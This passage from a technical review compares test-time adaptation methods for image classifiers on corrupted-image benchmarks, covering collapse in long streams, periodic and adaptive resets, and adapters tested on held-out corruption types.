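| Zoom blur | 58.0 | 89.2 | 85.9 | −3.3 |
| Snow | 74.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 | −3.2 |
| Frost | 58.7 | 83.8 | 81.4 | −2.4 |
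| Fog | 74.0 | 86.3 | 81.4 | −4.9 |
| Brightness | 90.7 | 92.1 | 87.8 | −4.3 |
| Contrast | 53.3 | 87.9 | 79.7 | −8.2 |
| Elastic transform | 73.4 | 78.0 | 74.3 | −3.7 |
| Pixelate | 41.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | −3.5 |
| JPEG compression | 69.7 | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 56.5 | 81.4 | 79.3 | −2.1 |

Carrying over adaptation from earlier corruptions helped on shot and impulse noise, which came straight after Gaussian noise, and slightly on glass blur. It reduced accuracy on the other 11 corruptions. Stream accuracy alone is misleading because it doesn't show this loss. On the contrast corruption, Tent without resets scored 26.4 points more than the source model but 8.2 points less than it would have with a fresh start. Recomputed statistics alone scored 87.4%.

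This pattern fits the evidence that corrections carry over best between similar corruptions. But the noise types also come first, before many errors can build up, so testing a single order cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of position.

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) compared several methods in a stream and on each corruption separately. Most did worse in the stream, but CoTTA did better on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The paper attributes this to CoTTA learning features that generalise. CoTTA also learns slowly, so it may just benefit from having more steps. Giving it the same number of steps on a single corruption would help distinguish the two explanations.

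### Changing the order and mixing corruptions

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, joined the 15 severity-5 sets of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 images and ran each method on ten orderings of the sets. With a ResNet-50, Tent averaged 15.6% accuracy, with a reported spread of 3.5 points between orderings, and CoTTA averaged 34.0%, with a spread of 0.7. Recomputing the normalization statistics gave 31.5% with almost no spread, as expected, since it keeps nothing from one batch to the next.

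Gradual changes should be easier for a model to adapt to than sudden ones. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022) explain in *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* that a model training on its own predictions needs most of them to be right, which is more likely if each change is small. They create intermediate steps by blending training images with test images or by giving training images the style of test images, so their method needs access to the training data.

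Tent still did poorly when corruptions changed gradually. In another CIFAR-10-C stream, Wang, Fink and colleagues raised each corruption from severity 1 to 5 and lowered it again before the next began. Tent's accuracy, averaged over ten corruption orders, was 69.3%, below both the source model (75.2%) and recomputed statistics (86.3%). CoTTA reached 89.6%. The stream was also longer, because each corruption appeared at nine successive settings, and this gave errors more time to accumulate.

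Corruptions can also alternate from one image to the next. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026), using a vision transformer that updated on one ImageNet-C image at a time. M2A, which trains the model on partly masked images, scored 57.6% when the corruptions came in separate blocks but only 10.4% when they alternated. RDumb, which regularly resets the model, scored 59.2% with separate blocks and 58.5% with alternating corruptions.

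A batch may also contain several corruptions, for example when one server handles images from many cameras. A single set of batch statistics fits such a mixture badly, and gradient methods have trouble with it too. If the gradients for two corruptions point in opposing directions, a step on their average doesn't help much with either. *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-Computed Source Statistics for Test-Time Adaptation* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai, 2022) found that mixing corruptions left a larger gap between the features of training and test images after adaptation.

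The CAFe method matches the correlations between features as well as each feature's mean and variance. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, too many to estimate all the correlations from a batch of 256 images, so CAFe divides the features into 128 groups and aligns each group separately. It requires feature statistics computed from the training data before deployment, but not the training images themselves.

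### RDumb and very long streams

Press and colleagues suspected that the usual streams were too short to reveal some failures. They built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run. Every image has two corruptions, and as the run proceeds, one grows stronger in small steps while the other fades. They chose the strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would have roughly constant accuracy throughout a run. This prevents a series of harder images from being mistaken for a failure of adaptation.

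They also proposed RDumb, which returns the model to its source weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets it uses ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on changes to important weights, so comparing RDumb with ETA shows the effect of the resets. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
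| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA looked stable on the shorter ImageNet-C stream, where resets added only 2.7 points. On CCC-Medium, resets raised its accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. CoTTA also fell below the source model on all three CCC levels, despite its built-in restoration.

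ETA loses little accuracy from resets because it learns quickly. On the four extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for tuning, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had improved. In a stream of these corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. Each corruption lasted about 780 steps at 64 images per step, so a model reset every 2,000 steps kept its weights through two or three corruptions, with almost no loss or benefit.

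RDumb's resets are not timed to changes of corruption, so its success does not measure the carry-over effect for particular pairs. It shows that over a long stream, keeping old updates hurts ETA more than it helps.

On CCC, RDumb beat EATA by an average of 4.5 points on seven of nine architectures and was 0.25 points behind on the other two. But resets can leave a model less accurate than the source model. On CCC-Hard, RDumb lowered a Swin transformer's accuracy from 9.3% to 8.0%.

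### When resets help

Resets matter less for newer methods that already limit how far the model drifts. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) added RDumb's resets to five methods on a ResNet-50. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | +6.2 | +20.4 | +9.5 |
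| EATA | +0.4 | +0.7 | +10.3 |
| ROID | −0.2 | −0.4 | +2.9 |
| CMF | −0.3 | −0.7 | +14.2 |
| PeTTA | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

ROID and CMF continually blend the adapted weights with a second set of weights that starts as the source model, and PeTTA pulls the weights back more strongly the further they move from the source. On the two easier levels, resets slightly reduced the accuracy of all three methods, so the adaptation they retained helped slightly. CMF still needed resets on CCC-Hard, where its accuracy was only 0.9% without them.

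Lim and colleagues also measured the immediate effect of each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard by comparing the ten batches before it with the ten after. About 60% of the resets helped, by an average of 4.3 points, and about 40% did harm, by an average of 11.6, so the average effect was a loss of about 2 points. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, but without any resets it would have collapsed.

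Their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for an early sign of collapse, which is that the model assigns too many images to a few classes. It averages the class scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities p_c and computes

C = Σ_c p_c log p_c

C is the negative entropy of the predictions, so it rises as they concentrate on fewer classes. If C exceeds its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. It then pulls weights that mattered for earlier corruptions towards their earlier values.

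ROID with ASR scored 51.4%, 42.8% and 22.2% on the three CCC levels, compared with 49.7%, 40.1% and 15.4% for ROID with RDumb's resets. Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on a small part of CCC-Hard, which may have contributed to the large gain there, but the same settings also improved ROID on their other benchmarks.

The case for keeping old updates is strongest when corruptions return. In another test, Lim and colleagues repeated a cycle of four severe corruptions 20 times. ROID improved from 35.3% in the first cycle to 38.0% in the last. With periodic resets it improved only from 35.6% to 35.8%, and with ASR from 35.7% to 43.0%. CoTTA, which learns slowly, improved from 18.8% to 37.2%. All four corruptions appeared in the first cycle, so the later gains show that learning can persist through other corruptions in between, but not that it transfers to an unseen shift.

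Resets can matter even more when a model updates on one image at a time. Doloriel and colleagues' method erases parts of each image and measures how much the prediction's entropy changes. It resets the model when the running average of this change exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. Adding the reset rule while keeping the same training loss raised accuracy from 37.8% to 62.3% on ImageNet-C and from 82.6% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10-C.

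In the same tests, SAR's accuracy fell to 18.0% on fog and 0.4% on contrast, and recovered only on the next corruption, elastic transform, where it reached 62.1%. SAR has its own reset rule, triggered by extremely confident predictions, but the rule evidently did not prevent the collapse on contrast.

Researchers still disagree about whether resets are a good solution. The survey's definition of continual adaptation excludes them, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and the interval between resets has to be chosen. The paper's alternative performs about as well as RDumb and doesn't require choosing an interval. Doloriel and colleagues acknowledge that their full resets discard anything useful learned from earlier corruptions, and suggest restoring the weights only partly.

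### Why some streams show no collapse

Tent did not always collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran it for 256 batches without a reset, cycling through six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5, and saw no sustained decline. When Gaussian noise and motion blur each returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was higher than on their first appearance, rising from 74.4% to 76.4% on the noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on the blur.

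These small gains may come partly from repeated images rather than from learning about the corruptions. Recomputing the statistics gave exactly the same score on both visits, which suggests that the same images came back, so Tent had probably already trained on them. The study also has no run with a reset at each change, so it does not measure the carry-over effect.

Their stream was short. The reported accuracies fit blocks of 2,048 images, or batches of 64, which would make about 16,000 images in all. The standard CIFAR-10-C stream has 150,000, and a CCC run has 7.5 million. Results for Tent on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 also suggest that length matters. Wang, Fink and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 33.5% over ten orders, and *ViDA* reported 37.4%. Press and colleagues found only 15.6%, on a stream that, according to Lim and colleagues, has ten times as many images per corruption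 as usual.

Stream length cannot explain all of the difference between these results. On the standard CIFAR-10-C stream, Tent was already less accurate than recomputed statistics on the fourth corruption, defocus blur. With 200 images per batch, it had made 150 updates by then, fewer than the 256 in Guha Majumdar and Saha's shorter stream. All 150 were on noise, while their stream changed corruption every 32 batches, which may have kept Tent from specialising too far. The dataset and network also matter. On CIFAR-100-C, with a different network and a stream as long as the standard CIFAR-10-C one, Wang, Fink and colleagues saw Tent's accuracy fall from 62.8% on the first corruption to 9.6% on the last.

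Tent also remained stable in *Dance Across Shifts* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a vision transformer and a single pass through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Tent reduced average error from 60.3% to 56.0% and lowered it on 14 of the 15 corruptions. This paper didn't include a run with resets either, so carry-over between corruptions could have helped or harmed the results.

Vision transformers can also collapse, even though they don't use batch statistics. In tests by Lim and colleagues, ETA lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on CCC-Easy from 54.9% to 45.1%, but raised a ResNet-50's from 33.9% to 43.2%.

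The learning rate may better explain Tent's stability in that study. Zhu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate in the CIFAR-10-C stream. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over 750 steps at 0.001, a weight could therefore move by about 0.75, which is a large change for a normalisation scale that starts near 1. Over 1,500 steps at 0.00001, it could move by only about 0.015. Such a small change makes collapse less likely, but it also limits how much the model can learn. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent reduced error in their study only from 44.0% to 43.5%.

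No study here varied stream length, architecture and learning rate separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Small differences in implementation can matter too. ETA with a ResNet-50 scored 1.1% on CCC-Medium in tests by Press and colleagues but 19.0% in tests by Lim and colleagues.

Hyperparameter tuning can also make a method look safer than it would be in use. Doloriel and colleagues tried two optimisers at three learning rates on ImageNet-C and reported each method's best result. Tent reached 56.2%, compared with 44.2% for the source model. A deployed system has no labels for finding the best setting, and a learning rate that works for one stream may be too high for a longer one.

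## Adapters tested on corruption types left out of their training

Streams of corruptions test transfer only indirectly, because the model keeps learning after each change. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* introduces Drift-TTA, which allows a more direct test because it does most of its learning before deployment, on simulated corruptions. The paper measures the method's accuracy on a corruption type left out of that training.

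### Correcting the representation block by block

A vision transformer processes an image in a series of blocks (12 in the models tested here). Each block outputs a list of numbers for every patch of the image. Averaging these lists over the patches gives one vector h_l for block l, and the sequence h₁, …, h₁₂ is the "hidden trajectory" of the title. Corrupting an image shifts this sequence away from the clean image's sequence. Across the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, the size of this shift had a correlation of 0.73 with the error rate. Both increase with severity, but the correlation was still 0.63 after the average effect of severity was subtracted.

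Drift-TTA tries to reverse the displacement with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. Where a layer of the original network computes Wx + b, the adapted layer computes

Wx + b + αABx

B reduces the input x to four numbers, and A expands them to the size of the layer's output. The correction is called "low-rank" because it can act in at most four directions. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 weights, while A and B together have 6,144. A starts at zero, so the network's behavior is unchanged at first. The number α, called a gate, sets the strength of the correction.

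Each training example consists of an image x and a cleaner version of it, x*. The adapted network processes x, the frozen network processes x*, and training minimises

Σ_l ‖h_l(x; adapted) − h_l(x*; frozen)‖² + ‖o(x; adapted) − o(x*; frozen)‖²

where o is the list of class scores. Two further terms keep the corrections small and discourage the adapters from altering the cleaner image. None of these terms uses class labels.

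At test time, the adapter weights A and B stay fixed. The vision transformer has three adapted layers in each block, for a total of 36 gates. The gates start at 1 for each batch, and gradient steps adjust them to lower the entropy of the predictions before the model classifies the batch. The gates are then reset, so nothing carries over to the next batch, and any transfer to a new corruption has to come from the adapters.

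Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, also added a trainable component to undo part of a corruption, a small network in front of the classifier. The network initially passes images through unchanged and learns only from the test images, so it has no earlier training on other corruptions.

### Training with and without clean images

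The source-dependent variant trains the adapters to recover a clean image's representation from a corrupted copy of the image. Training used 2,000 images for the CIFAR experiments and 3,000 for ImageNet.

The source-free variant needs no clean images. It takes an already corrupted image, adds more of the same corruption and trains the adapters to recover the representation of the less corrupted version. Suppose, along one direction in representation space, clean images are at 0, corrupted images are at 3 and further corrupted ones are at 5. The adapters learn to move the representation from 5 to 3. If they apply the same correction of −2 to an ordinary corrupted image at test time, its representation moves from 3 to 1, which is closer to that of a clean image.

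This works only if strong and mild versions of a corruption displace the representation in similar directions. One of the additional training terms counteracts it by discouraging the adapters from changing the image at severity 3, although the term's weight is only 0.05. Developers still need to know how to simulate each training corruption to make the images worse.

### Results on the fifteenth corruption type

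For each of the 15 standard corruption types, the researchers trained a separate adapter on the other 14 at all severities and tested it on the one left out at severity 5. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100-C for ViT-B/16 with gate tuning. PEA, the feature-alignment method, adapts to the test corruption itself instead of training on simulated ones.

| Held-out corruption | No adaptation | Drift-TTA without clean images | Drift-TTA with clean images | PEA |
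|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.0 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Shot noise | 42.4 | 72.2 | 78.5 | 64.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.1 | 45.3 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| Glass blur | 47.5 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 65.9 |
| Fog | 57.1 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Contrast | 44.0 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 86.4 |
| Elastic transform | 64.5 | 71.9 | 75.6 | 70.7 |
| Pixelate | 47.7 | 63.7 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| JPEG compression | 57.5 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 64.4 |
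| Mean of all 15 types | 61.6 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 75.7 |

Average accuracy rose by 13.3 points without clean images and by 16.6 points with them. Tent, SAR and EATA did not raise average accuracy on the same model.

The exception is impulse noise, where the source-free variant lost 8.8 points. Impulse noise sets some pixels to extreme values and leaves the rest unchanged, while Gaussian noise changes every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar failure to transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise. But the difference between kinds of noise cannot fully explain the loss, because the variant trained with clean images gained 20.9 points on impulse noise. The source-free variant also gained 4.4 points on the impulse noise in both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

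Gate tuning may have contributed to the loss. On impulse noise, calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was 12.5% with the frozen source-free adapter and 24.9% after gate tuning. Lowering entropy raises confidence, so the tuning probably made the model more certain of wrong answers. The results do not include the frozen adapter's accuracy on this corruption, so it is unclear whether the loss came before or after the tuning.

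Small differences between the two variants are uncertain. Results for the source-dependent variant come from only 2,000 CIFAR images, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point at 75% accuracy, while those for the source-free variant come from 10,000. Each experiment was run only once.

The gains on ImageNet-C were much smaller. Average accuracy rose from 55.5% to 60.2% without clean images and to 60.7% with them, below SAR (62.7%) and PEA (64.5%). Accuracy on fog fell by 1.2 and 2.1 points, respectively. The adapters' training set had only about three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which may have been too few. On CIFAR-10-C, a smaller transformer improved from 76.5% to 86.3% without clean images and 87.2% with them, compared with 83.7% for PEA.

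### One adapter and four further corruptions

Using 15 separate adapters gives Drift-TTA an advantage over methods that use one model for every corruption. The researchers therefore trained a single adapter on all 15 standard types and tested it on the four extra types from Hendrycks and Dietterich. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5. The Drift-TTA figures are for frozen adapters with every gate set to 1, so subtracting the unadapted accuracy from them gives a transfer gain.

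| Corruption | No adaptation | Without clean images | With clean images | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 38.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 | 64.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.6 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 80.9 |
| Spatter | 85.3 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| Saturate | 80.7 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Mean | 68.9 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 79.5 |

Gate tuning raised the source-free average to 82.6% and left the other average at 83.4%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training before deployment.

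The gain also came mostly from two corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which account for about 96% of the total with clean images. Both have close relatives among the 15 training types. The model made fewer errors on spatter (simulated splashes) and saturate (altered colour intensity) to begin with, but this does not fully explain the difference. The adapter removed 68% of the errors on speckle noise and 47% on Gaussian blur, but only about 7% on spatter and 6% on saturate. PEA removed 14% of the errors on spatter and 25% on saturate, so larger improvements were possible.

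On ImageNet-C, Drift-TTA raised the average over the four corruptions from 62.9% to 66.6% without clean images and to 67.4% with them. Gate tuning raised these figures to 67.2% and 68.4%. PEA scored 67.6%, so only the version of Drift-TTA with both clean images and gate tuning beat it.

### How closely the test and training corruptions are related

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* calls each corruption type a "family", so when its leave-one-family-out test excludes one kind of noise or blur, the training set still contains closely related kinds.

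The comparison with PEA suggests that training on these related corruptions matters. With clean images, Drift-TTA beat PEA by about 15 points on Gaussian noise and 14 on shot noise, but PEA was ahead by 7 on fog and 11 on contrast. Drift-TTA can still help when the corruptions are less closely related. Its 31-point gain on contrast may come partly from training on fog, which also washes out the image but belongs to the weather group.

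Leaving a whole group of corruptions out of training would be a harder test, but the standard groups don't always reflect which corruptions are similar. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaved more like noise than blur for the augmentation methods they studied, probably because it shuffles nearby pixels. A test of transfer to unfamiliar noise should therefore exclude glass blur and the three noise types from training. Mintun and colleagues also warn that the four extra corruptions resemble the standard 15, so they are poorly suited to testing robustness to dissimilar corruptions.

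In another experiment, they sampled 100,000 transforms from AugMix, a training method that blends simple image edits, and ranked them by similarity to CIFAR-10-C. Training on about 100 of the most similar transforms gave slightly better accuracy than the full method, while training on the least similar ones reduced accuracy by around 5 points. They recommend treating corruptions like any other small dataset, with dissimilar sets for development and testing.

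Few studies test adapters on corruption types left out of their training. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, uses the same split into 15 training types and four extra test types. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) trains networks to adapt to new groups of images. Its training corruptions include Gaussian noise, shot noise and three kinds of blur. It tests the networks on impulse noise, motion blur, fog and elastic transform, along with stronger versions of two training corruptions. Impulse noise and motion blur again closely resemble corruptions in the training set.

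Doloriel and colleagues held out a whole group of corruptions to test their method, which hides part of each image during adaptation. The version that hides patches had the lowest average error on the held-out corruptions, but the versions that hide individual pixels or fine detail had near-chance accuracy on every one of them.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) compares five training techniques on 19 corruption types at severity 3. One, which makes a network robust to worst-case changes in the training distribution, reduced error on 15 types but increased it by 6.2 points on contrast and 2.6 on fog. A test set with many kinds of noise and blur could hide such losses, which is another reason to hold out whole groups of corruptions.

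There are no results for Drift-TTA with a whole group of corruptions left out of training. There is also no comparison with adapters of the same size trained on the same 14 corruptions with ordinary class labels, which would show how much of the gain comes from aligning internal representations and how much from training on simulated corruptions. Comparisons with methods such as Tent and PEA cannot separate these two effects, because those methods are not trained on simulated corruptions.

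### What the theoretical bound allows

The developers of Drift-TTA also derived a limit on how much worse its corrections can become on new corruptions. In words, the remaining mismatch can grow with the statistical distance between the training and test conditions. In symbols,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2σ²(√(dκ) + κ)

R is the average squared difference between the adapted network's outputs, including its internal representations, and their targets. These differences have d components, each with variance σ² in training. κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their distribution at test time from their distribution in training.

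The formula assumes that the training differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so R_train = dσ². If d is 100 and κ is 1, the allowed increase is 2σ²(10 + 1) = 22σ², or 22% of R_train. If κ is 25 instead, it is 2σ²(50 + 25) = 150σ², or 150%.

This fits the larger gains on closely related corruptions but does not predict them. The formula gives an upper limit, so the mismatch may stay small even on a very different corruption. A smaller mismatch also may not improve accuracy, and the researchers state that the bound does not guarantee it will. Calculating κ for the source-dependent variant requires clean versions of the test images, which a deployed system does not have. The bound covers only fixed adapters, not the tuning of the gates.

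### Training a second network to do the adapting

Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Network Adaptation*, avoided the problem of related training corruptions by training without any. They trained a second network, called a controller, to adjust a frozen main network. The controller receives the main network's predictions and some other information about the test images. It outputs a scale γ and an offset β for several layers, changing each activation x to γx + β. The controller sets these values in a single pass, whereas Tent changes similar scales and offsets by gradient steps.

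The controller has 5 to 20% as many weights as the main network. It trains on the same clean data, so all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are new to it. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

| Method | Additional information | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 76.2 | 38.3 |
| Tent | None | 75.3 | 53.8 |
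| Gradient steps | Coarse labels | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Controller | Coarse labels | 83.3 | 58.8 |
| Nearest neighbours alone | Similar training images | 74.4 | 47.4 |
| Gradient steps | Similar training images | 75.4 | 48.4 |
| Controller | Similar training images | 75.6 | 45.1 |

The coarse labels divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 45 broad groups, and the model receives the group of each test image, which partly reveals the correct answer. Ruling out every class in the other 44 groups would by itself correct some errors, so the controller's 20.5-point gain on ImageNet-C is not comparable with the gain from a method that uses no test labels.

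Replacing these labels with the classes of 20 similar training images reduced the gain to 6.8 points. The controller then did worse than both Tent and a classifier that used only the similar images. It still improved on the source model under corruptions that neither network had seen in training.

The same issue arises in depth estimation. The controller received the true depth at about 30 pixels per image and reduced the average error on corrupted images from 5.74 to 1.68 (in hundredths of the depth unit). A network that filled in the missing depths from those pixels alone, without using the image, reached 1.72. The image corruption could not affect the 30 measurements, so much of the apparent robustness came from them. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the controller generalises partly because the additional information is less affected by the shift.

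The controller's clearest advantage is speed. In timing tests on depth, it took about 0.01 seconds to reach an accuracy that took gradient steps three to five seconds. Continual gradient steps eventually did slightly better on the corrupted images, with an error of 1.48, because they could learn from the corruption itself.

More recent methods generate low-rank adapters instead of scales and offsets. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains a network to propose several adapters for a single input, without gradient steps at test time. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) generate one adapter from a small set of unlabelled images and use it for all other images from the same place.

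They tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera counts as a separate shift. The network trained on labelled images from 212 cameras, then generated adapters for each new camera from 16 of its images. With ViT-B/16 as the main network, the better of the method's two versions scored 39.2 on macro-F1, compared with 35.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Macro-F1 is averaged over species and penalises both missed animals and false identifications. With four images from each new camera instead of 16, the method kept about 97% of its score.

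Kamakshidasan and colleagues also tested adapters generated from one camera's images on another camera's images. On a group of 44 cameras, this lowered macro-F1 by 22 to 24 points compared with the matching adapters. The baseline is the matching adapter, not the unadapted model, so the difference does not measure transfer gain. Cameras also photograph different species, so a mismatched adapter may fail because it favours the wrong animals, as well as because of differences in lighting or background.

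Increasing the number of training cameras from 53 to 212 raised macro-F1 on unseen cameras by 11.4 points, and increasing it from 212 to 1,476 raised the score from 37.8 to 44.4 for one version of the method. The score with mismatched adapters hardly changed, from 16.4 with 53 cameras to 17.6 with 1,476. The additional cameras made the network better at generating an adapter for a new camera, but that adapter was still of little use on a different camera.
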